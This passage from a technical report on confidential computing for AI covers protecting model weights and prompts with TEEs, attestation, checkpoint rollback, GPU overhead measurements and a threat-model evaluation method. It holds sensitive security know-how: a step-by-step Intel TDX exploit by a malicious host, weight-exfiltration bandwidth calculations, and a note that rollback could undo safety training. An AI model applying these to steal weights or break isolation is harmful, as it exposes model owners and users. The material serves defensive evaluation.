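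A laboratory with a secret model would not want to publish its training program. It could keep the log private and require two reviewers to approve each policy before the KMS accepts it. The reviewers would have to check the TEE's outputs especially carefully, because a researcher could hide pieces of the weights in the logs and metrics that training programs write. If the TEE releases only ten four-byte numbers per step, 100,000 steps produce 4 megabytes of output. The weights of a 41-billion-parameter model take up 82 gigabytes at two bytes each, so very little of the model could escape that way.

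Researchers also need to look at intermediate values when a run goes wrong. They could do that on a small model with public data, outside the protected cluster, though this would not reproduce every fault that appears at full scale. The inconvenience is probably a major drawback of confidential training.

### Admitting the workers

In Google's system, a root TEE runs the training program and sends parts of the work to worker TEEs. Before sending a worker anything, the root opens an encrypted channel using the Noise protocol and checks the worker's measurements. Daly and colleagues do not explain what binds the attestation evidence to the channel. Given the relay attacks on attested TLS, an implementer should include a value from the established session in the evidence.

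One root can easily check a few workers. In large GPU clusters, however, workers exchange gradients directly, and having each of 1,000 workers check every other would involve 499,500 pairs. A service in its own TEE could check each worker once and give it a short-lived certificate for that run. The certificate would identify the approved program and contain the worker's public key, and workers would accept connections only from machines with such a certificate.

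*EnclaveX* already provides most of such a service. Its Configuration and Attestation Service checks the evidence from a confidential VM and its GPU, then issues a signing key. A module in the VM's kernel then measures the training or inference application and signs the result. The service releases the application's secrets only if that measurement also matches the policy.

The second check is needed because a Kubernetes administrator may be able to open a shell inside a confidential VM. If the keys were released to the whole VM, the administrator could take them. *EnclaveX* gives the keys only to the application and disables memory dumps in the guest's kernel. This protection is weaker than hardware isolation because a flaw in the guest's kernel would expose the application. A training image that allows no shell is safer.

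Neither check would catch a worker with a forged report, which TEE.fail and DDRop make possible. The admission service should therefore also compare each chip's identifier with a list of the laboratory's own machines.

### Dataset keys with several owners

Google's KMS runs on a group of TEEs that keep identical records using Raft, a protocol that lets them agree even if some fail. It releases the keys for uploaded data only to software that the access policy allows. The keys also expire. If they last 30 days and Google collects data for six days, the training program has 24 days left to produce results. Daly and colleagues describe the expiry as "best-effort", so it does not guarantee deletion.

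If several owners contribute data, each could keep its dataset key in its own KMS and release it only after approving the program. Training would start once every owner had approved the same measurement. This protects the records during training but doesn't stop the finished model from revealing them. Google uses differential privacy to limit this risk. The program adds random noise so that the model depends very little on any one phone's data, and auditors can read the published program to confirm that it adds the noise.

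Data owners can also keep their data on their own machines. Daly and colleagues mention Intel's OpenFL, which runs SGX enclaves on those machines. The enclaves hide the model from the data owners, and the central server can verify which code produced each update before using it. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) uses an enclave only to add up the updates. Each client encrypts its update for the enclave, and the server sees the sum but not the individual updates. This requires far less protected computation, but each client must be able to train the model on its own hardware, which rules out phones for large models.

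### Checkpoints and rollback

Google's program encrypts its recovery data with a key from the KMS, and the root TEE signs the data. These measures do not prevent rollback, because a host could delete the newest checkpoint and restart the program from an earlier one, which also has a valid signature.

In a system with differential privacy, a program that releases the same result again with different noise can expose data, because averaging nine such results would reduce the noise to a third. The KMS therefore records which recovery data belongs to the latest release and updates that record in the same atomic operation as the release.

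Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that saves recovery data after every round and releases a model every ten rounds. If the root TEE fails during round 206, its replacement may resume from the data saved after any of rounds 200 to 205. It rejects older data, because resuming from it would make the program release the model from round 200 a second time.

A host could use rollback to undo the last stage of a language model's training, including safety training, and present the earlier weights as current. A stricter KMS could accept only the newest checkpoint. But researchers sometimes want to return to an earlier one, for example after training becomes unstable, so the KMS would need to let two people approve an exception. As with encrypted weights for inference, the authenticated data should also identify the run, the step and each piece's position.

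Frequent code changes also make it harder to resume training from a checkpoint. In Google's system, only the program and software that saved recovery data can open it. If a researcher fixes a bug in week five of a training run, the corrected program cannot open the checkpoint from week four. The laboratory then needs a rule that lets the new version open the old version's checkpoints, and whoever writes that rule has as much power over the weights as someone who can edit a KMS policy.

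### Replacing a worker and handing over the weights

Machines in a large cluster fail often. A replacement worker would go through the same admission as any other and load its state from a checkpoint or from another worker. The admission service also has to exclude the old worker, because the host may have only paused it and could resume it later. The service can revoke the old certificate and have the remaining workers agree on new channel keys. *EnclaveX* claims to guarantee that only one VM holds a given identity at a time, which would help exclude the old worker.

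At the end of a run, Google's program releases the model in plaintext, which makes sense for a model that goes to millions of phones. An owner who wants to keep the weights secret would instead have the training TEE encrypt them, using the envelope encryption that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe for inference. The inference server could then obtain the key through the usual attested release, and training would leave no plaintext copy of the weights.

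The hand-over usually takes several steps, however. Developers test a new model, fine-tune it and often convert it to a smaller number format before they serve it. The programs for these steps all read the weights, so each has to run in a TEE and go through the same approval. Running even one evaluation script on an ordinary server would put a plaintext copy of the weights outside the TEE.

### What Google gained

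Google's new system reached more phones than the old one. The old system had to train on whichever phones were available at the time. Over 38 days, it used data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Because the data is already on the server, the program can also space out each phone's contributions evenly, which reduces the noise that differential privacy requires.

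Daly and colleagues report that an English model's privacy budget, which limits how much the model can reveal about one phone's data, was about a third of the old model's. Training took three weeks instead of two months. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, neither typing speed nor how often users corrected suggestions got significantly worse.

The comparison omits the added privacy risk of moving the typed text off the phone, where it stayed under the old system. Google's servers now store the text in encrypted form, and its secrecy depends on the TEEs and the KMS. An attack such as Fabricked could expose the text itself rather than gradients. The operator can also see which uploads the program uses in each round, though not their contents.

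This work is still far from training language models. The experiments used as few as 14 machines, and Daly and colleagues expect much bigger models to need GPUs and faster communication between the root and the workers.

### Checking training without hiding it

Some researchers avoid the problem of scale by running training computations outside the TEE and using the TEE to check them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) calls it impractical to train today's large models on one server, let alone inside that server's TEE. Its system, AFTune, fine-tunes a model on ordinary accelerators and then recomputes parts of the fine-tuning in CPU TEEs. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) keeps the random numbers, the model's state and the optimiser (the program that updates the weights) in a CPU TEE. An untrusted GPU computes the gradients, and the TEE recomputes a random sample of them.

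With either method, the provider can show a customer that it trained the model as agreed. But an ordinary GPU needs the weights and the examples in plaintext, so neither method hides them from someone who controls the GPU. The methods help a data owner who doubts the provider's honesty, but do little to protect a model owner against theft.

### Overhead on one server

One server is now large enough to train some models worth protecting. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* timed training steps on a 41-billion-parameter model across eight protected B200s, using the same paired method as for inference. It also tested a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

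| Model and number format | Step without protection | Step with protection | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion parameters | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The researchers report a training overhead of 10 to 13 per cent, excluding the 8-bit run. They attribute all of the overhead to encrypted traffic between GPUs and consider it a hardware limit that software can't remove.

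Slower links alone can't explain the figures. The same study measured a loss of speed between four GPUs that would make each exchange take about 19 per cent longer, so even a step consisting only of exchanges would slow down by about 19 per cent, not 24. For slower links to explain the 16-bit run's slowdown, the GPUs would have to spend about 71 per cent of each step waiting for exchanges. Part of the loss probably comes from fixed delays for each exchange or each command from the CPU. If so, software could recover some of it by sending fewer, larger messages.

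The researchers' explanation for the 8-bit result is also doubtful. They argue that 8-bit arithmetic shortens the step, so communication takes up a larger share of it, but in their tests the unprotected 8-bit step took longer than the 16-bit one. Their advice to use the 16-bit format is still sound, since it was faster with and without protection.

### Why an H100 study found a 41-fold slowdown

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, reported far larger slowdowns. With four H100s, protection made a training step take 8.68 times as long on average across six models, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, an older language model. With eight GPUs, a GPT-2-XL step took 81.8 times as long.

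They studied data-parallel training, in which every GPU holds the whole model, processes its own examples and then adds its gradients to everyone else's. The GPUs usually do this in a ring. With *n* GPUs, they pass partial sums around for *n* − 1 rounds and the finished sums for another *n* − 1. In each round, a GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives, which makes

2 × 2 × (*n* − 1) = 4(*n* − 1)

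cryptographic operations per exchange, or 12 for four GPUs. PyTorch, a common training library, splits GPT-2-XL's gradients into 142 exchanges so that it can send some while it is still computing others. One step therefore needs 142 × 12 = 1,704 operations.

Lee and colleagues obtained these numbers with their own programs, which encrypted the traffic on the GPUs, because NVIDIA had not released a driver that supported its encryption between GPUs. They compared their programs with a real confidential H100 and found differences of about 1 per cent for language models and up to 16 per cent for image models. That comparison used a single GPU, so it did not test the exchange of gradients between GPUs, which caused the slowdown.

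The workload made the slowdown worse. With GPT-2-XL, each GPU had only enough memory to process one example per step, which left little computation to overlap with the exchange of about 6 gigabytes of gradients. The B200 tests used GPUs that encrypt their links with only a modest loss of speed, and split the model across the GPUs instead of copying it to each one. The two studies' results are therefore not directly comparable, and the 10 to 13 per cent figure is the better guide for a Blackwell server.

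The H100 study's advice to combine gradients into larger exchanges is still useful. When Lee and colleagues did this, the slowdown for GPT-2-XL on four GPUs fell from 41.6-fold to 3.03-fold. The exact gain is uncertain because the nine 430-megabyte transfers they list for the best setting total only 3.9 gigabytes, while the default setting sends 6.4. When they split the weights between two GPUs, protection added only 21 per cent overhead.

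### Saving a 574-gigabyte checkpoint

Checkpoints have to leave the GPUs through the slow encrypted links to the CPU. Suppose a checkpoint of the 41-billion-parameter model contains 14 bytes per parameter: 2 for the working weight, 4 for a more precise master copy, and 4 for each of two running averages that the optimiser keeps. Its size is

41 × 10^9 × 14 bytes = 574 GB.

If the eight GPUs hold equal shares, each has to send about 72 gigabytes. This takes about 7 seconds at the 10 gigabytes per second that *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* measured for each GPU. A run that stopped for 7 seconds every hour would lose 0.2 per cent of its time.

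The confidential VM then has to encrypt the checkpoint again for storage, because the keys for the GPU links disappear when the session ends. One processor core encrypted about 13.9 gigabytes per second in the same study, so eight cores would need about 5 seconds, and they could start while data was still arriving. Writing the file to disk may well take longer than either the transfer or the encryption.

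Loading the checkpoint after a crash could be slower. The study lists the transfer speed to the GPU as 10 gigabytes per second in one place and 3.5 in another, without explaining the difference. At the lower speed, loading would take about 20 seconds.

### Between servers and racks

None of these measurements covers more than one server. NVIDIA supports confidential computing with encrypted links on up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs, while frontier models are trained on thousands.

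Confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, so gradients sent between servers have to pass through the CPUs. If two servers each train a copy of the 41-billion-parameter model and combine their gradients after every step, each server has to send 82 gigabytes per step, at two bytes per gradient. *Confidential LLM Inference* cites a limit of 3 gigabytes per second for confidential H100 machines. The transfer would take 27 seconds at that speed, which is longer than the 15.8-second step itself. It would take 2 seconds at the 40 gigabytes per second of ordinary machines. Nobody has published the equivalent speed for B200 servers.

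Trusted I/O would remove the detour through the CPU if both the GPU and the network card supported it. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, add that any PCIe switch between the CPU and the GPU must also be able to forward the encrypted traffic. A buyer therefore has to check every device on the path.

The Vera Rubin NVL72 raises the limit from eight GPUs to 72, but traffic between racks travels over Ethernet, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026). NVIDIA offers encryption for that traffic at up to 800 gigabits per second through its DOCA networking software, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. Sending the 82 gigabytes at that speed would take less than a second. Who holds the keys remains an open question for a model owner. If the cloud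 provider controls the network cards that encrypt the data, the encryption protects the data from wiretappers but not from the provider.

Attesting a whole cluster is also unfinished work. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two NVIDIA engineers, announced a conference talk in June on the company's multi-server solution for Vera Rubin. They said it is challenging to attest dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system. They listed several open problems, including how to tie separate components together so that nobody can relay evidence from one machine or substitute another. OpenPcc has this problem with one CPU and one GPU, and a training cluster has it with thousands of components.

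Cloud companies are starting to sell parts of the solution. In October 2026 CoreWeave announced that customers could control the keys to their stored training data and have a key system require attestation before releasing those keys. CoreWeave already encrypts its backbone network, but it runs the encryption equipment itself. Protection during computation is still only planned. The company "intends to" extend it across CPUs, GPUs and NVLink on eight-GPU Rubin servers, beginning with selected bare-metal machines. It did not announce protected training across several of those servers.

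## A security evaluation model applied to the designs

CoreWeave's customers can control some keys today, but protection during computation is still planned. Many confidential services mix working and planned protections, which makes them hard to compare. To judge a new system, a reader can break its promises into separate claims and fill in seven items for each.

| Item | What to write down | Example |
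|---|---|---|
| Asset | What needs protection, and whose it is | The model owner's weights |
| Adversary | Who might take it, and what that person controls | An administrator of the host |
| Claim | What the adversary supposedly cannot do | Read the weights from memory |
| Mechanism | The part that stops the adversary | Memory encryption and the GPU's firewall |
| Assumption | What must be true for the mechanism to work | The firmware has no exploitable flaw |
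| Evidence | The reason to believe the assumption | Outside reviews of the firmware |
| Damage | What the owner loses if the assumption is false | All the weights, permanently |

Designers usually publish the claim and the mechanism, but the evaluator often has to work out the assumption. Most successful attacks on TEEs have broken an assumption. TEE.fail, for example, broke one about physical access, not the encryption itself.

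An evaluator should ask for more evidence when a breach would do more damage. For example, a leaked prompt harms one user, but stolen weights cannot be recovered. The Confidential Computing Consortium, as quoted by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, aims only to ensure that attacking a TEE is not "economically or logically viable". An evaluator should therefore also compare the cost of each attack with the asset's value to the attacker.

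### Six adversaries

A *remote intruder* has no authorised access and comes in over the network. In the worst case he takes over everything outside the TEE.

A *host administrator* controls the hypervisor, the host's operating system and its firmware, but has no physical access to the machine. The definition includes firmware because some attacks require control of it. Khandelwal reports in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* that both attacks require control of the hypervisor, and that Mior also requires control of the BIOS.

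Someone with *physical access* can open the server. This may be a technician, a courier or the owner of the building.

A *supplier* makes or delivers a chip, firmware, a software library or a build tool. It may be dishonest, but it may also be a victim of theft or subject to a court order.

An *insider who approves* software or keys can change what the TEE runs or who gets the weights, without attacking anything.

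A *malicious user* has a valid account and sends requests meant to steal the model, reach other users' data or cause harm elsewhere.

One party can have several of these roles. A customer who runs a proprietary model on its own servers is a host administrator with physical access, and probably also a user. For its virtual-machine design, NVIDIA lists what each party is trusted by the others to do and what that party must never have. The platform operator, for instance, is trusted to maintain availability and launch the VM correctly, but not to hold weights or keys. Such a list helps an evaluator find adversaries the designer overlooked, because a party could abuse any trust placed in it.

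### Systemic and introduced risks

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the risks into two kinds. Systemic risks come with the components: a flaw in the processor's isolation, a malicious change at a vendor, a stolen signing key, or a breakthrough in codebreaking. Introduced risks come from how someone assembles the components, even if each one is sound. Examples are a KMS policy that too many people can edit, a tunnel that lets the TEE contact more services than it needs, and a build server restored from a snapshot that already contained malware.

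An operator can't repair a systemic flaw in a chip but can watch for disclosures and install patches quickly. For introduced risks, the white paper recommends security reviews, defence in depth and exercises in which a hired team attacks the system.

The boundary between systemic and introduced risks is not always clear. The white paper lists a KMS that checks attestation signatures incorrectly as a systemic risk, but if the model owner wrote that KMS, the owner introduced the mistake. A systemic flaw also becomes an introduced one if the verifier still accepts the old version once a patch exists. To prevent this, an operator can have the verifier reject versions below the minimums given in Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*. For an AMD flaw disclosed in February 2025, the minimum safe versions are 4 for the bootloader, 24 for the SEV-SNP firmware and 219 for the microcode.

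Passing attestation does not rule out either kind of risk. Attestation identifies the chip, the firmware version and the measured software, and all three can match the policy even if the firmware has an unreported flaw. In the Mior attack, XCA got AMD's security processor to pass its own start-up checks even though critical memory protections had never been set up. Introduced risks mostly lie outside the attestation report, since no measurement covers the KMS's list of administrators or the laptop a developer used to write the code.

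The verifier can also have flaws. Intel (2026) disclosed in August 2026 that its library for checking TDX evidence could return too little detail for a customer to judge a platform's security. Intel rated the flaw as medium severity.

### Ranking the evidence

From weakest to strongest, the kinds of evidence are roughly these:

1. Documentation shows what the designer intends. Readers can find a bad design in it, but not a bad implementation.
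2. Published binaries let researchers study the software that runs, if attestation ties the live servers to those binaries.
3. Reproducible builds let researchers read source code instead, which is much faster. Like published binaries, they make inspection possible but don't show that anyone has done it.
4. An outside audit shows that specialists have looked. Usually the company under review pays for it, and the scope and the deadline limit what the auditors can find.
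5. A formal proof covers every case within its model and nothing outside it.
6. Bounties and sustained attack test the real system, including the parts that nobody thought to model. An unclaimed bounty is weak evidence, however, unless capable people have tried to claim it.

This ranking applies only to evidence about the same thing. A proof about one start-up routine is less useful to a buyer than a thorough audit of the whole service. Formal analysis can also find flaws that auditors miss, such as the relay attack on Meta's Private Processing, which two audits had missed. All evidence becomes outdated as the system changes, because it describes only the version examined.

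#### The reviews of Intel TDX

Intel has repeatedly let its largest customers examine TDX. Google reviewed version 1.0 before its release, working from the source code with Intel's engineers. Google Project Zero (2023) reported ten vulnerabilities and five areas for further hardening, and Intel fixed all ten vulnerabilities before the final products came out. According to SecurityWeek, only two of the flaws were memory errors, and logic errors were the most common type. One flaw could have let an attacker run code in a privileged mode and compromise every confidential VM on the machine.

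TDX 1.5 added live migration, which moves a running confidential VM from one server to another. Microsoft's researchers reviewed this version for four months. *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel* (Hania, Villard et al., 2024) describes 29 lines of attack that yielded six vulnerabilities, three of which broke TDX's central security guarantee. To exploit one of these, the host could create a malicious VM, export it as if for migration and obtain the transport key from a colluding VM. It could then replace the recorded measurements with those of a legitimate customer's VM and import the result. The processor would sign a genuine report containing the false measurements, and the customer's server would release its secrets to the malicious VM.

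Google returned to version 1.5 in 2025, this time with a machine to test on and AI tools to help search the code. The TDX module had grown by 34,862 lines since version 1.0. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*, report five vulnerabilities. Four leaked memory from the TDX module itself. The fifth gave a malicious host full access to a customer's VM:

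1. The host starts to import a VM that has already passed attestation and received its owner's data.
2. It interrupts the import after the TDX module has copied in the VM's security settings.
3. It calls another function, meant for creating new VMs, with debug mode switched on and a deliberately invalid value in a later field.
4. The function switches debug mode on, reaches the invalid value and stops with an error, but doesn't undo the change.
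5. The host resumes the import. The module doesn't check the settings again, and the host can read the VM's memory.

The host could do all of this on a single server. Intel has fixed the flaw, and Google found no sign that anyone had used it against its customers. Swidowski and colleagues advised customers to confirm from the attestation report that migration is disabled until the fix is fully deployed. Keeping migration disabled afterwards is sensible unless the service needs it, since both attacks depended on it.

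Valamehr (2026), in *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*, counts another 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggestions from the five-month review. Neither review of version 1.5 covered MCHECK, the firmware that verifies the processor's security configuration, although Hania and colleagues write that everything they examined relies on it. Google could not get MCHECK's source code. Google also excluded side channels that reveal which memory a VM accesses. Two months after the report came out, Intel responded in *TDXRay* (2026) to a paper on these side channels. Intel says the researchers claim that a malicious host can infer sensitive data by watching caches and timing. It answers that the software inside the TEE should avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets, which leaves the problem to whoever writes the model server.

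More flaws followed in August 2026. Google Cloud warned that a privileged host could use them to bypass attestation checks or decrypt guest memory. It said it had already updated its servers. Intel (2026) rated one of the related advisories high severity.

The number of published flaws depends heavily on how hard people have looked, and Intel let outsiders look, so the count doesn't show that TDX is worse than its competitors. Skilled reviewers have found serious flaws every time they have looked, so an evaluator should expect more of them and ask how quickly the operator installs fixes and whether the verifier then rejects the old version.

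#### NCC Group's review of AWS Nitro

Amazon's cloud, AWS, runs on its own Nitro System, which combines custom cards, a security chip and a small hypervisor. Nitro Enclaves, the system's form of TEE, use the same hypervisor. AWS hired NCC Group to assess seven security claims, including that no employee can log in to a host, that no administrative interface can reach customers' content, and that hosts run only tested and signed software.

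*Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the German edition of the report, finds that the design fully supports all seven security claims. Redford and Kuan relied mainly on interviews with AWS engineers and on AWS's documents. They did no practical testing and did not examine the implementation in detail. Their scope excluded the hypervisor, firmware, Nitro cards and physical security, and they state that they can't guarantee that AWS built what it described.

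The review supports only the conclusion that the design would keep employees out if AWS built it as described. This is useful, but only slightly stronger evidence than documentation. Others present it as stronger. Liguori, writing for AWS in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, says the report "validates" the claims, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite it as third-party verification of how AWS implemented its limits on operators.

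The TDX report is much stronger evidence than the Nitro report, including about the parts where the reviewers found nothing, because they had the source code and a machine to attack. Buyers therefore can't conclude that Nitro is more secure just because its report found no gaps and the TDX report found five vulnerabilities. Redford and Kuan also list a paper that applies model checking, a formal method, to the boot code in AWS's data centres. For that code, the paper is potentially better evidence than the interviews.

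### The designs compared

In the table below, "yes" means the design has a specific defence against the adversary. "Partly" means the defence has a known gap or depends on someone's good conduct. "No" means the published design relies on others, or on ordinary controls such as locked doors, to stop the adversary. Implementation bugs don't count, because counting them would penalise the systems that outsiders have studied most. Like the grades in *OpenPcc*, these grades are based on public material, so a company may have defences that it hasn't described.

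| Design and main asset | Remote intruder | Host admin | Physical access | Supplier | Approving insider | Malicious user | Main public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's planned system, weights | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | No | Documentation |
| NVIDIA's on-site designs, weights | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Documentation, outside study of the H100 |
| Cohere, prompts | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Reproducible VM image, by Cohere's account |
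| Apple's own servers, prompts | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Binaries, outside research, bounty |
| Apple on Google Cloud, prompts | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Documentation, binaries promised |
| OpenPcc prototype, prompts | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Source code, developers' own tests |
| Google Private AI Compute in 2025, prompts | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Outside audit |
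| Meta Private Processing, prompts | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Two audits, formal analysis |
| Google's keyboard training, typed text | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes | Published training programs |

Most designs get "partly" against host administrators because they exclude side channels or rely on processors with the exposure that TDXRay describes. Apple gets a higher grade because it also controls and attests to the software on the host, though an administrator of its newer Google Cloud servers might still test protections that Apple has not yet switched on. Google's training system gets the only "yes" against malicious users because it uses differential privacy.

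The supplier column is almost empty because only Apple's Google Cloud version requires two independent roots of trust, and only for its most sensitive components. Using several suppliers doesn't by itself provide this protection. If one stolen CPU key is enough to pass attestation, adding an NVIDIA GPU gives an attacker another supplier to target.

### A worked evaluation: a licensed model in a rented data centre

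Suppose a model owner licenses a 400-gigabyte model to a service provider. The provider has 20 servers, each with Intel TDX processors and eight NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, in a data centre that it rents from a third company. That company's technicians can open the racks. The model owner runs the KMS on its own premises, and the provider's customers encrypt their prompts for the attested TEE. The assets to protect are the weights and the prompts.

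| Adversary | Claim | Mechanism | Assumption | Evidence | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder | Taking over the host yields only ciphertext | Confidential VM, encrypted storage and prompts | The code that reads requests has no exploitable bug | An audit and test attacks, still to be done | Prompts, and possibly the weights |
| Provider's administrator | Cannot read memory or start altered software | TDX, GPU firewall, key release | Firmware is current and side channels leak little | Reviews of TDX; less for Blackwell | Weights and prompts |
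| Landlord's technician | Cannot tap a server unnoticed | Locked racks, escorts, inspections | Nobody is ever alone with an open server | Site records; none for the hardware | Weights, prompts and forged attestation |
| Supplier | No single supplier can expose the weights | None | Intel's stored secrets stay secret | Intel's documentation | Weights |
| Approving insider | No one person can release the key | Approval by two people | The two don't collude, and read what they approve | A staged attempt and the KMS log | Weights, with no trace in attestation |
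| Malicious user | Cannot read other users' prompts | Separate caches for each user | The inference software keeps users apart | Timing tests | Prompts |

The claim about suppliers fails because nothing supports it. TEE.fail has shown what an attacker can do with a forged Intel report. The model owner can partly support the claim by releasing keys only to the 20 listed processors and also requiring a signature from each server's Trusted Platform Module. Otherwise it should delete the claim and accept that it trusts Intel.

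The technician is the hardest adversary to exclude. De Meulemeester and colleagues write that someone can install their DDRop board in minutes, so a list of approved visitors isn't enough. Each visit needs an escort who works for neither the landlord nor the provider, and the KMS should remove any opened server from its list until the model owner's own inspector has checked it. These measures will slow down repairs. They also don't cover tampering before the servers arrive, so the first inspection has to take place on delivery.

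A bug in the request-handling code could turn the remote intruder's attack into theft of the weights. The provider can slow the theft with a limit on outgoing bandwidth, as in the draft SL5 standard. In the B200 tests, a server generated about 2,500 tokens per second for 32 simultaneous users, which is roughly 10 kilobytes of text. A limit of 100 kilobytes per second leaves room for encryption and message headers. Through a 10-gigabit connection, 400 gigabytes would take a little over five minutes. At the lower limit it would take

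400 × 10^9 bytes / 10^5 bytes per second = 4 × 10^6 seconds, or about 46 days.

An attacker who compromised all 20 servers could send a different part from each and finish in 2.3 days. The limit therefore helps only if someone watches the traffic and can shut down the servers within a day. It also has to be enforced by equipment the compromised servers can't reconfigure.

#### Tests before the real weights arrive

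The model owner can run the following tests with a worthless model of the same size. Deployment should stop if any of them fails.

1. Start a VM with debug mode on, then one with migration enabled, then one on outdated firmware. The KMS must refuse the key each time.
2. Keep the approved firmware but change one byte of the kernel. The KMS must refuse.
3. Start the previous release of the server software. The KMS must refuse.
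4. Send valid evidence from a genuine server that is not on the list. The KMS must refuse.
5. Combine one server's CPU report with a GPU report from another. The KMS must refuse, so it needs a record of which GPUs belong to which processor.
6. Place a machine between a customer and the server that forwards the attestation evidence but ends the encrypted connection itself. The customer's program must not send its prompt.
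7. Have one administrator try to change the key policy alone. The attempt must fail and alert someone at the model owner.
8. Send prompts that contain unique marker words, crash the server, and search the logs, disks and network traffic. No marker may appear in plaintext outside the TEE.
9. Withdraw a running server's permission to use the model. It must erase the weights within the agreed time.

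Even when the system passes every test, the model owner should refuse to deploy if it can't rebuild the server image and get the same measurement, if the landlord won't accept escorts, or if the firmware has a serious known flaw without a fix. It should also refuse if the model is valuable enough for a state to spend heavily on stealing it, because tapping a current server's memory is cheap and the main obstacle is the escorts, who can be bribed or deceived.

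### What no TEE addresses

A customer can train an imitation of a model on the model's answers. One server generating 2,500 tokens per second produces 216 million tokens a day, or about 6.5 billion in 30 days. The imitation may be poor, but every request used to collect the answers would be authorised and every attestation valid. A service that hides who its users are makes it harder to limit each customer's use and look for systematic questioning. Even with Apple's one-time tokens, someone can get more allowances by using more devices.

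Harmful use by authorised users poses a similar conflict. The TEE hides a customer's request for help with a cyberattack just as it hides a patient's medical question, so the provider's staff can't review it. The provider can run a filter inside a TEE, as Google does to check answers against its policies, and the filter can refuse a request without showing it to anyone. It is difficult to decide what the filter should report. If it sends suspicious prompts to human reviewers, confidentiality depends on how often it is wrong, but if it reports only totals, nobody can investigate a dangerous user. A provider should at least include the filter in the measured software and tell users exactly what leaves the TEE.

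Flaws in approved code are the most direct threat to the weights, because an attacker who exploits one is already inside the TEE. Isolating programs from each other within the same TEE helps little. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) advises developers to treat an enclave as a single trust zone and to assume that an attacker who compromises any component has compromised the whole enclave. Apple's use of a separate confidential VM for keys follows the same reasoning.

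Attackers can reach such a flaw through network replies as well as prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an attacker on the host can pose as a server that the TEE contacts, for instance to look up an internet address or fetch a key, and send a malformed reply. The libraries that parse these replies run next to the plaintext weights, so they need the same scrutiny as the code that reads prompts.
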